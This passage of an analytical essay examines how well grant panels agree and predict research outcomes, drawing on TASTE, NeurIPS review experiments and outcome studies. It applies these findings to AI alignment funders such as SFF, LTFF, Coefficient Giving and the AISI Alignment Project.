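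The proposals were also unusually alike. One model wrote them all, and the selection favoured those that most resembled proposals by human researchers. About 72% of the scores were a 2 or a 3. This range restriction would lower agreement even among good judges, as it would for the 25 NIH applications, which had all won funding.

Overall, discussion did not make the separate pairs agree more with each other, which matches the Finnish and American experiments with duplicate panels. It may have made confidence more informative, since agreement rose to 68% for researchers who were strongly confident afterwards. Among those judgements, agreement reached 83% when the two scores differed by at least two points, but this figure is based on at most 19 comparisons and has a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 94%.

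Baig and colleagues argue that the discussion added information, because averaging a strongly confident researcher's first scores with their partner's gave only 57% agreement. But the gap between 57% and 68% is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The evidence that strong confidence and discussion together identify more reliable judgements is better, though still thin. Baig and colleagues also left out judgements on another 24 questions, partly because agreement on them was much lower. The proposals in those questions came from a slightly different process, but excluding data for low agreement makes agreement look higher than it was.

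### Where the 77% comes from

The study's headline figure for human researchers, 77%, comes from a small and deliberately easy part of the data. Baig and colleagues were building a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with accepted answers, so they looked for pairs of proposals in which one was clearly better. They kept a pair only if one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart.

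This left 166 pairs, but four proposals each appeared in more than 20 of them. The researchers then limited each proposal to ten pairs, which reduced the total to 92. The ten reviewers had each scored about 54 proposals, enough to form about 14,000 pairs in total, so the benchmark contains less than 1% of the possible comparisons.

Most of the 92 pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore took a score for each proposal from someone in the opposing pair and checked whether the two scores came out in the same order as the original researcher's. They did so 77% of the time in the 85 pairs that could be checked without a tie. Other reasonable choices give different answers:

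- A stricter check, which uses only researchers who had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers 50 pairs.
- Removing the four most frequent proposals gives about 70%, on 52 pairs.
- Changing which pairs to drop at the ten-appearance limit gives anything from 70% to 82%.

The accepted answers also reflect few people's opinions. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92, and three supplied 79.

The 77% therefore estimates how often colleagues would agree with a researcher who is sure that one proposal is much better than another. A panel choosing between proposals near its funding line mostly makes the kind of comparison that this filter removed, so the 53% and 49% in the full data are a better guide for those choices.

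### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. Most often (23%), the researchers had different expectations about an empirical question, such as how well a technique would work outside the experimental setting. In 21% of cases, they gave different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. Confusing text caused 6% of the disagreements, and uncertainty about whether the proposal answered the question caused 5%. The rest had other causes.

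These causes call for different remedies. Closer reading and a better literature search might settle about a third of the disagreements. Different expectations are harder to resolve in a meeting, but a funder could record them as forecasts and later check who was right. How much weight each quality should get depends on what the funder wants. In one discussion, one researcher preferred a proposal because it was a simple first step that nobody seemed to have taken, while the other thought it lacked novelty. They understood each other's reasons but kept their rankings.

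The misreadings are not surprising, because the researchers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it. The proposals were only 200–300 words long, but real reviewers usually have more time and more to read. With more time, the researchers might have agreed more.

They might also have agreed more if they had been judging applicants as well as proposals, because the NIH reviewers in Forscher and colleagues' study agreed more about the investigator than about any other criterion.

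All ten researchers came through two institutions, the MATS research fellowship and Constellation, an AI safety research centre. People from the same circles might agree more than a wider group would, so the researchers' low agreement is unlikely to come from belonging to very different schools of thought. But none had more than four years' experience in the field, and more senior researchers might do better.

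In December 2025, before the main study, Baig and two colleagues, all of whom work in the field, generated 40 proposals with a model and submitted their two favourites to Anthropic's fellowship programme without revealing who had written them. At the selection meeting, others in the same field ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last. Two proposals prove very little, but these results suggest that people in the same field can disagree widely about a proposal's merit.

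The TASTE data show little sign that these researchers mark down new ideas. Baig and colleagues used five models to judge which proposal in each benchmark pair was more novel and which was more tractable. The researchers tended to prefer the proposal rated more novel (correlations from 0.36 to 0.51) and to reject the one rated more tractable. Studies of Swiss and European panels found the reverse, but the TASTE result mostly reflects the preferences of three people, who were not spending any money. A preference for novelty could also be a shared error. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so TASTE cannot show whether the researchers preferred the better ones.

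### How language models compare

The 19 models in the original study matched the benchmark's answers between 41% and 60% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, though only narrowly above chance, and guessing could explain all the other scores. The luckiest of 19 independent guessers would also score about 60% on a test this short. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% when the researchers let it reason for longer.

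Comparing these scores with the human 77% somewhat favours the humans, because the benchmark kept only judgements made after a discussion, and the models judged without one. The models' low scores also mean only that their judgements matched these researchers' preferences poorly. They don't show whether the researchers or the models would choose more successful projects.

### Two committees for the same papers

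Machine-learning conferences provide much larger samples, though their reviewers judge finished papers rather than proposals. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the reviewing for NeurIPS, had two separate committees review the same 166 submissions. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101. The first committee alone accepted another 22, and the second alone accepted another 21. They disagreed on 26% of the papers. If each had accepted the same number at random, they would have disagreed on about 39%.

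Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The overall disagreement rate was only 26% because most submissions were rejected by both.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was several times larger. Beygelzimer and colleagues, who organised the repeat, reported that two committees disagreed about 23% of 882 papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would again have changed under a different committee. Decisions had not become noticeably more arbitrary as the conference grew.

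These results imply a correlation of roughly 0.55 between the two committees' judgements. If each paper had three or four reviewers, that corresponds to an agreement of 0.23 to 0.29 between individual reviewers. The conversion is rough, because committees discuss papers as well as averaging scores. But the figures are similar to those for grant proposals, which suggests that machine-learning reviewers are neither unusually good nor unusually bad at agreeing. If two such committees could each accept only a tenth of submissions, as a funder with little money might, they would have about 36% of their choices in common.

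Authors know their work better than reviewers do, but they also disagree about its quality. At the 2021 conference, Rastogi and colleagues asked authors with several submissions to rank their own papers. Co-authors disagreed about which of two joint papers was better in about a third of cases, roughly as often as authors disagreed with the reviewers. Authors also overestimated their chances, typically giving a paper a 70% chance of acceptance when about a quarter were accepted.

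Cortes and Lawrence later followed up on the 2014 submissions in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Among accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores did not correlate with later citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores were associated with more citations, as in the ICLR data used to test golden tickets. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Range restriction could explain part of the difference between the two groups.

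### Predicting which idea will work

Citations measure attention, which comes partly from acceptance at a famous conference. Much of machine learning allows a more direct test, because two methods with the same goal can be compared on the same benchmark. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and asked people to judge from the descriptions which had performed better.

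The researchers recruited 25 experts in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. The experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers' system was right 64.4% of the time on the same questions. It was a language model that could look up papers and had been trained on the outcomes of 6,000 other pairs.

The two percentages match 22 and 29 right answers out of 45. If the test was that short, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%, so they may have had some skill. The system's result still suggests that the descriptions contained clues the experts did not use. The system had learned from thousands of known results, whereas reviewers seldom find out how the proposals they scored turned out. It was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, including some written by AI.

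Success on a benchmark is a narrow outcome, and it suits AI safety research less well than machine learning in general. A study of whether a model is hiding its intentions, for example, may have no benchmark to measure its success. Researchers also filter their ideas before publishing, which removes many obvious failures and makes the remaining comparisons harder. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), which assembled 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 benchmark rankings, likewise describes the outcomes as very hard to predict.

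*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had 24 experts work on eight machine-learning problems where they could learn from results as they went, rather than having to predict everything in advance. The experts chose which experiments to run, and an AI agent wrote the code and reported the results. Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 AI models tested, needed 2.3 times less computing time to match the best expert attempt on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

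Jaffe and Sherburn's result does not contradict the models' poor scores on TASTE, because judging proposals and steering experiments are different tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with clear scores and quick feedback, which reviewers don't get. But their result makes it risky to infer from TASTE that models have poor research judgement in general. It also suggests that a funder could learn more from a short pilot project than from another reviewer's opinion of the proposal, at least where early results are meaningful.

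### How opinions changed once the work was done

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) found in two stages that some ideas seem better when proposed than they prove to be. In the first stage, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, researchers in natural language processing reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. They rated the model's ideas as more novel, at 5.64 on a ten-point scale compared with 4.84 for the human ones. Agreement between reviewers was low. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups, the groups' sorting of ideas into the best and worst quarters matched 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

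In the second stage, reported in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each to carry out. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas. The model's earlier advantage disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

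Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most comparisons of scores with results, because the more promising ideas did not go to the more capable people. The study also saw ideas through whether or not reviewers had liked them, which grant funders almost never do. The first reviewers had collectively overrated a whole class of ideas. Reviewers of the finished papers could see weak results and gaps in the experiments that were not apparent in the plans.

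The study covered only 43 projects, too few to estimate precisely how well an idea's first score predicted its second. The second score is still an opinion, given after someone other than the idea's inventor had worked on it for a few months. The inventor might have rescued the idea when the first experiments failed. For funders, the most worrying possibility is that fluent writing misled the reviewers, since applicants can now use language models to polish any proposal.

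### Looking back at early grants

*2018–2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Nuño Sempere, 2021) is the closest thing to an outcome study of an actual alignment panel. It reviews grants by the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on risks from AI and other long-term problems. Sempere searched for public information on what each grantee had done and judged the result against what one might have expected of the grant.

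| Sempere's judgement | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 17 grants that Sempere could judge, 11 (65%) met or exceeded expectations. Sempere could not judge another six, which account for 36% of the money. If all six failed, the overall success rate would be 48%, and if all succeeded, it would be 74%. A lack of public results could mean that a project failed, but some grants may have paid for study or private advice that produces little public evidence. Sempere also left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a possible conflict of interest.

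Sempere made all these judgements alone, mostly without contacting the grantees, and knew which projects the fund had chosen to support. A second, independent assessor would have shown how much the ratings depended on Sempere's own views. The researchers in TASTE agreed little about plans, so they might well disagree about results too. The grants also covered work outside AI alignment.

Even perfect ratings would leave the panel's skill uncertain, because Sempere measured success against expectations. A panel that correctly expects little of mediocre projects would score as well as one that finds excellent projects and correctly expects a lot. Six grants exceeded expectations and six fell short, as would happen if the expectations were about right on average. To learn whether the fund had chosen well, someone would also have to trace the applicants it turned down.

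## What the evidence implies for small, closely connected alignment panels

Almost everything known about grant panels comes from large public funders of ordinary science. Whether it applies to AI alignment depends on how alignment funders make decisions, and four of the best known decide very differently.

### Who decides at four funders

The Long-Term Future Fund comes closest to the usual idea of a small panel. In 2020 it had five managers and received roughly 50 applications in each of three rounds a year, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, a retrospective by one of the managers. By 2023 an individual manager evaluated each grant and chose the method. In a discussion of *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a respondent guessed that managers made explicit numerical estimates for 5–20% of grants. *Request for Feedback* (2020), a draft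 conflict-of-interest policy for the fund, sets out which ties managers must disclose to one another, which the fund must document publicly, and which rule out a grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through temporary evaluators called recommenders. Twelve took part in 2025, six in a main track and three each in tracks on freedom and fairness, and nine agreed to be named, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. Tallinn draws similar curves for the value of deferring to each recommender. Software then allocates money for each recommender in turn, giving it to the applicant that recommender values most at that point, and Tallinn can adjust the result. An applicant therefore needs only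 one recommender who wants to fund it.

Before that, an applicant normally needs a Speculation Grant, an early award approved by a "trusted individual." Tallinn or an adviser chooses these individuals, who may remain anonymous. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had such a grant. In an earlier round, recommenders voted on one another's declared conflicts. Anyone with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not fund it.

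Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, relies on its own staff to review grants. Its technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a MATS advertisement for a fellowship in which fellows help lead grant investigations. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, a public summary of an internal document, applies to all staff.

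The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project looks most like a conventional science funder. The institute describes two stages in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). In the first, Research Sponsors, who are experts at the institute, judge short expressions of interest. In the second, the sponsors help shortlisted applicants write full proposals, which a separate panel assesses before a Selection Board decides. The institute keeps the sponsors off the panel to avoid "advocacy bias" and considers conflicts of interest from the first stage.

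The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for alignment research funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its report *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. About 95% of the unsuccessful applications were rejected at the first stage, based on a form that allowed 500 words for the research problem, 500 for deliverables and 200 for the budget. The planned timetable in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, also from the institute, left one week between the deadline and the shortlist.

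### How small, and how connected

The Long-Term Future Fund's panel was small in 2020, but the Alignment Project's is not. SFF had twelve recommenders, but the three in the freedom track directed $13.99 million, or 41% of the $34.33 million total, although the fund had expected them to direct $2–4 million. The shortage of evaluators extends beyond any one panel. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 Coefficient Giving hiring post, says that philanthropists hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars within several years but that most of it depends on "a tiny number" of advisers.

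The funders document many of these connections. Coefficient Giving says that many of its staff are active in, or have close personal ties to, organisations and communities that benefit from its grants. It considers these ties a source of both useful context and conflicts of interest.

In 2026 Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) grant process, asked nine organisations for their opinions on 30–35 proposed grants. According to SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC had previously recommended funding for these organisations or worked with them. Four agreed to be named, and three of those, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, were recommended for funding in 2025.

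The Alignment Project's backers and advisers also have ties to the field it funds. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, whose own systems alignment researchers study. Yoshua Bengio, one of the seven expert advisers that the UK AI Security Institute names, founded LawZero, one of the 60 grantees. The advisers' stated job is to guide the programme's direction and research focus, so Bengio's connection is evidence of a small field, not of favouritism. The grantees also include economists at Yale and MIT and physicists at Stanford, so the programme is less closed than a fund whose applicants mostly know its managers.

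### Does low agreement carry over?

The direct evidence is TASTE, in which two AI safety researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time. No alignment funder seems to have published a test in which two panels independently judged the same applications. But reviewers in biomedicine, social science and machine learning have agreed only modestly, and the same is probably true in alignment.

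SFF's published amounts are not a further test, though they look like one. Of the 88 recommendations in the 2025 announcement, 46 include money from both the main and freedom tracks, 14 from only the main track, 25 from only the freedom track, and three from neither. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, got $46,000 from the main track and $1,561,000 from the freedom track.

A small contribution from a recommender does not necessarily mean a low opinion of the applicant, because the software divides the funding among recommenders. Suppose one recommender ranks an applicant first and another ranks it third. The first may meet all of the applicant's needs while the second is still funding two applicants they prefer, so the second contributes nothing despite thinking highly of the applicant. To measure agreement, SFF would have to compare the recommenders' curves, preferably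 as they stood before any discussion.

### Does weak prediction carry over?

Nobody has measured how well an alignment panel's scores predict results, and it is unclear what such a study should count as a result. Baig and colleagues point out that research on risks from future AI systems often has no ground truth to check it against. An experiment can show that a method stops today's models from deceiving their users, but researchers may not learn for years whether it would work on a much more capable model, possibly too late to guide funding.

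This makes the criticism of alignment panels as hard to prove as the defence. If scores did not predict citations, a funder could fairly reply that citations were not its goal. It would be easier to check whether projects delivered what they promised, and the Alignment Project will review each final report for that purpose. But a team can deliver every planned paper and dataset without reducing any risk.

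The NIH studies also followed grants for particular projects, whereas SFF mostly recommends general support for organisations or research groups. A recommender who backs an organisation is betting on its staff and on projects they have not yet planned. An organisation's success may be easier to predict than the result of one experiment, because a good team can drop a bad idea. However, choosing organisations for their staff may also reward fame.

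When reviewers score alone, low agreement limits how well their scores can predict research quality. If two alignment reviewers' scores correlate at 0.1, as TASTE suggests, the average of four has a reliability of 0.31 and cannot correlate more than about 0.55 with true quality. The actual correlation could be anywhere below that. For now, a reasonable working assumption is that alignment panels predict quality weakly, but this is an inference from other fields.

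### Do these panels mark down new ideas?

Some alignment funders explicitly reward novelty. The Alignment Project, for example, has innovation as one of its five criteria and requires proposals to go "beyond incremental improvements to existing work". But an application must pass all five criteria, including feasibility, so an unusual idea with top marks for innovation can still fail because its method looks uncertain. Franzoni and Stephan think novel work loses out elsewhere for the same reason.

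Novelty is also harder to define here. One funded project applies mechanism design, the economics of rules and incentives, to the control of AI systems. The tools are familiar to economists but may be new to an alignment reviewer. A panel could accept many such borrowed ideas and still reject one that contradicts its members' theory of where the danger lies. Conversely, a panel that prizes originality may neglect dull replications that would show whether a popular safety method works.

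SFF's rules should protect a proposal that only one recommender likes, much as a golden ticket does, but they can't help a proposal that all twelve recommenders misjudge in the same way.

In 2025 SFF added a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated member that allocates money according to the average of everyone's curves. It accounted for $3.58 million, including $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI. SFF could later compare organisations that got most of their money through this average with those that got most of it from one enthusiastic member. The comparison would be rough because many organisations got money both ways, but the records already exist.

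The finding that reviewers penalize novel proposals is the least certain to apply to alignment panels. In TASTE, researchers preferred proposals that models rated more novel, and no alignment funder has published acceptance rates by novelty.

### Does closeness help or harm?

Li found that NIH gained slightly more from close reviewers' knowledge than it lost through their bias. Li studied reviewers who had cited the applicant's work, not those with personal ties, so the result supports keeping reviewers who know the topic. It provides little evidence about keeping an applicant's friends, former employers or funders, but in a small field the reviewers who know the topic often have these ties too.

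NIH could exclude people with personal ties and still have enough reviewers, since an average meeting had 30 members. Suppose each member of a five-person panel has a disqualifying tie to 30% of applicants, independently of the other members. For about 16% of applications, two or fewer members would be left to decide. At the same rate, a panel of 30 would still have about 21 members on average. A strict conflict rule therefore weakens a small panel much more than a large one, while a lax rule gives any favouritism more influence on a small panel.

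SFC consults its advisory organisations, which have no vote, partly because they work in the areas where a proposed grant might do harm. But SFC typically tells recommenders only how many organisations were for and against. It keeps individual responses among its staff and funders so that the organisations can speak freely. Recommenders who see six against and two in favour cannot tell whether the six found separate flaws, repeated the same rumour or disliked a competitor. They would learn more from a summary of the reasons, without names.

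Closeness between reviewers and applicants probably does more good in alignment than at NIH, because insiders know more that outsiders cannot easily find out. It probably also does more harm, because applicants have fewer alternative funders. It is unknown which effect is larger. The harm should be worst where the same few people shape several funders' decisions.

### What alignment funders can do that NIH reviewers cannot

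Most studies of grant review examine the scores reviewers give to written proposals. An alignment funder can also call an applicant's former collaborator, ask the applicant what result would make them abandon the plan, and start with a small grant, adding money only if the work goes well. Defenders of small panels can fairly argue that a poor record at scoring proposals is weak evidence about this kind of judgement.

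The Alignment Project gives shortlisted applicants about four weeks with a sponsor, who can question the method and help fix it. It then normally pays in monthly instalments as grantees report on milestones. SFF can start with a small Speculation Grant. According to its 2025 announcement, one group working on the theory of AI agents received $20,000 early and a total recommendation of $165,000. Recommenders can also conclude that an early grant was too large, as when they recommended $85,000 for the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, which had already received $235,000.

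However, there is seldom enough time for these grants to serve as trials. For the main round of 2026, speculators could approve grants until 6 May, and SFF planned to announce its recommendations in September. A grantee can hire someone in four months but can rarely finish research. The following year's recommenders could use the results, but SFF changes its recommenders every round.

A recommender from the 2026 round complains in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that nobody is responsible for following applicants from year to year, and that recommenders lack access by default to what professional grantmakers know. SFC had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work. One task was to glance at 150–200 applications in an hour, or 18 to 24 seconds each. The recommender could not do this and thinks they read no application in full. SFC replied that it required only a skim of about 200 proposals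 and opinions on 50, and that recommenders divided up the closer investigations. Even so, 30 hours allows at most 36 minutes for each of the 50, before subtracting time for meetings.

The defence is therefore strongest for funders with permanent staff, such as Coefficient Giving, and weaker for panels that meet once. The same critic still guesses that SFF's choices achieve more than half of what a better process could with the same budget. Renewing grants based on results also does not remove errors that panel members share, because a panel that wrongly believes a line of research matters will probably also overrate its results.

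### A fifth reviewer for a panel of four

Suppose four insiders score a proposal. Each one's error has a variance of 1, and any two insiders' errors correlate at 0.5. By the formula for shared errors, they are worth

4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent reviewers

The variance of their average error is therefore 1/1.6, or 0.625. If an outsider joins them whose errors are independent and have variance v, it becomes

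(4² × 0.625 + v) / 5² = (10 + v) / 25

The outsider again helps more than a fifth insider would, as long as v is below 5. The funder can reduce the error further by giving a less accurate outsider less weight. The last column below uses the weight that minimizes the final error.

| Fifth reviewer | Panel is worth, with equal weights | Panel is worth, with the best weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 1.6 |
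| Another insider | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Outsider, as accurate as an insider (v = 1) | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Outsider with four times the error variance | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Outsider with eight times the error variance | 1.4 | 1.7 |

If all members are weighted equally, adding the least accurate outsider makes the panel worse than it was with four members. A funder will not know v, so it will have to guess the weights. An outsider may also have absorbed some of the insiders' views. If the errors of an equally accurate outsider correlated at 0.25 with the insiders' errors, the equally weighted panel would be worth 1.9 independent reviewers, which is still more than it would be worth with another insider.

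The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and TASTE suggests that it is too high for at least some choices. Reviewers' scores reflect true quality as well as errors, so the scores must correlate at least as strongly as the errors do. If the scores correlate at only 0.1, the errors correlate at 0.1 at most, and four insiders are equivalent to at least 3.1 independent reviewers. With errors correlated at 0.1, a fifth insider would raise that figure to 3.6, and an equally accurate outsider would raise it to 4.0. The insider would become the better choice once v exceeded 1.8.

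Reviewers on an alignment panel could hardly agree about some choices and nearly all make the same mistake about others, though both cannot be true of the same set of scores. Insiders could disagree almost at random about which of two interpretability projects is better while sharing a mistaken belief that interpretability deserves most of the money. The 53% agreement in TASTE would not reveal such a belief, because it came from comparing proposals that answered the same research question. If every researcher overrated that question, all the proposals would gain equally. Outsiders would help more with the shared belief than with the disagreement, provided that the funder asks them about priorities as well as individual proposals.

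### Separate first scores and outside reviewers

The easiest improvement is to record every reviewer's score before any discussion. SFF's recommenders can see one another's notes while they work. In 2026 one of them entered curves implying that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, then raised some of the limits after the person who wrote the complaint objected. The change may have corrected a mistake in using the software, but it also shows how easily one person's view can affect another's figures.

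Reviewers' first scores are independent only if each reviewer has also read the application for themselves. The critic reports that recommenders often relied on AI summaries of the long applications. If a summary left out the one experiment that made a proposal worthwhile, everyone who relied on it would make the same error, even without speaking to one another. Separate scores are also of little use if the funder discards them after the meeting.

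Outside reviewers cost more, but not much compared with the grants. If one outsider spent three hours on each of the Alignment Project's 101 full proposals, the roughly 300 hours of work would cost about £30,000 at £100 an hour, or 0.1% of the programme's £27 million. Finding suitable people may be harder than paying them. An economist can judge whether a proof about incentives is correct but may not know whether its assumptions describe any real AI system.

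A funder could ask outsiders to rate the method and insiders to rate the relevance, and keep the two ratings separate. This would fail if insiders routinely dismissed the outsiders' ratings. Every proposal would need an outside reader for the process to be fair.

### Tie-break draws and separate funders

A tie-break draw suits a funder that ranks proposals and awards a fixed number of grants. The Alignment Project could have used one for finalists that its panel could not separate. A draw would fit SFF's process badly, because SFF decides how much each organisation gets and so has no single funding line. Swiss experience suggests that tie-break draws are cheap and acceptable to applicants but decide few awards. A draw also cannot help a proposal that a panel wrongly placed far below the funding line. Before holding a draw, an alignment funder would also have to remove any project that might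 do harm.

Having several funders decide separately does more to counter shared error, provided their judgements are independent. Suppose an excellent but odd proposal has a 20% chance of acceptance at each of three funders. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If all three always reach the same verdict, it stays at 20%. In 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund and another programme, Lightspeed Grants, made recommendations at the same time with different recommenders, according to the fund's announcement. The Alignment Project also lets each backer score applications by its own criteria, though they all start from the same shortlist.

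When funders decide separately, applicants fill in more forms, and two funders may both pay for something that one would have covered. The 2026 recommender complains that SFF gives too little weight to what other donors would fund anyway. Sharing that information prevents waste, but if funders also share their opinions of applicants, their three judgements can stop being independent. Each funder could record its own view of an applicant before they exchange budgets and planned grants.

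The same arithmetic applies to harmful projects. If three independent funders each have a 10% chance of approving a harmful project, there is a 27% chance that at least one will. SFC can refuse to facilitate a grant whose downside seems too large, and it expects to refuse more often if AI makes the world more chaotic. Independent decisions are therefore safest when a project's worst likely outcome is wasted money. A funder has more reason to ask others for objections before funding research that might spread dangerous capabilities.

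### Following up rejected applicants

Of these options, only tracing rejected applicants could show what a panel missed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has already published part of a comparison group. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn funded, so that other donors can consider them. But recommenders liked these applications, and the ones they dismissed would provide more useful evidence. A funder could ask all applicants for permission to contact them in three years, then have assessors from outside its circle judge what each had done, with or without a grant. The comparison would mislead if the assessors could tell who had won grants or if people whose projects had failed did not reply.

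The larger obstacle is the small number of applicants. If the Alignment Project rated the results of its 60 funded and 41 rejected finalists, its panel's scores correlated 0.2 with those results, and the money itself made no difference, the funded group should do better by about 0.32 standard deviations. A study of one round would detect that gap only about one time in three, and a study of three rounds of the same size would detect it nearly four times in five. Studying only the funded projects is no easier, since a sample of 60 can reliably reveal only a correlation of about 0.35 or more. The extra rounds may not happen soon, because the UK AI Security Institute says on its page for *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

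Funders could pool their records if they agreed on one way to rate results. The Alignment Project already has 16 backers that could adopt a common form. But pooling adds fewer cases than it seems to, because the same organisations apply to several funders and would appear in more than one dataset. Money from one funder also affects how well another funder's rejected applicants do.

SFC could measure agreement among recommenders within a single round, but it would have to wait for results to measure how well they predict. SFC says that its software records every edit a recommender makes, so it may already be able to recover many first opinions. If twelve recommenders each scored 50 of 200 proposals, each proposal would get three scores on average, enough to estimate single-reviewer agreement to within about 0.1. SFC would need to assign the 50 at random, because recommenders who choose their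 own will mostly pick proposals that already interest them.
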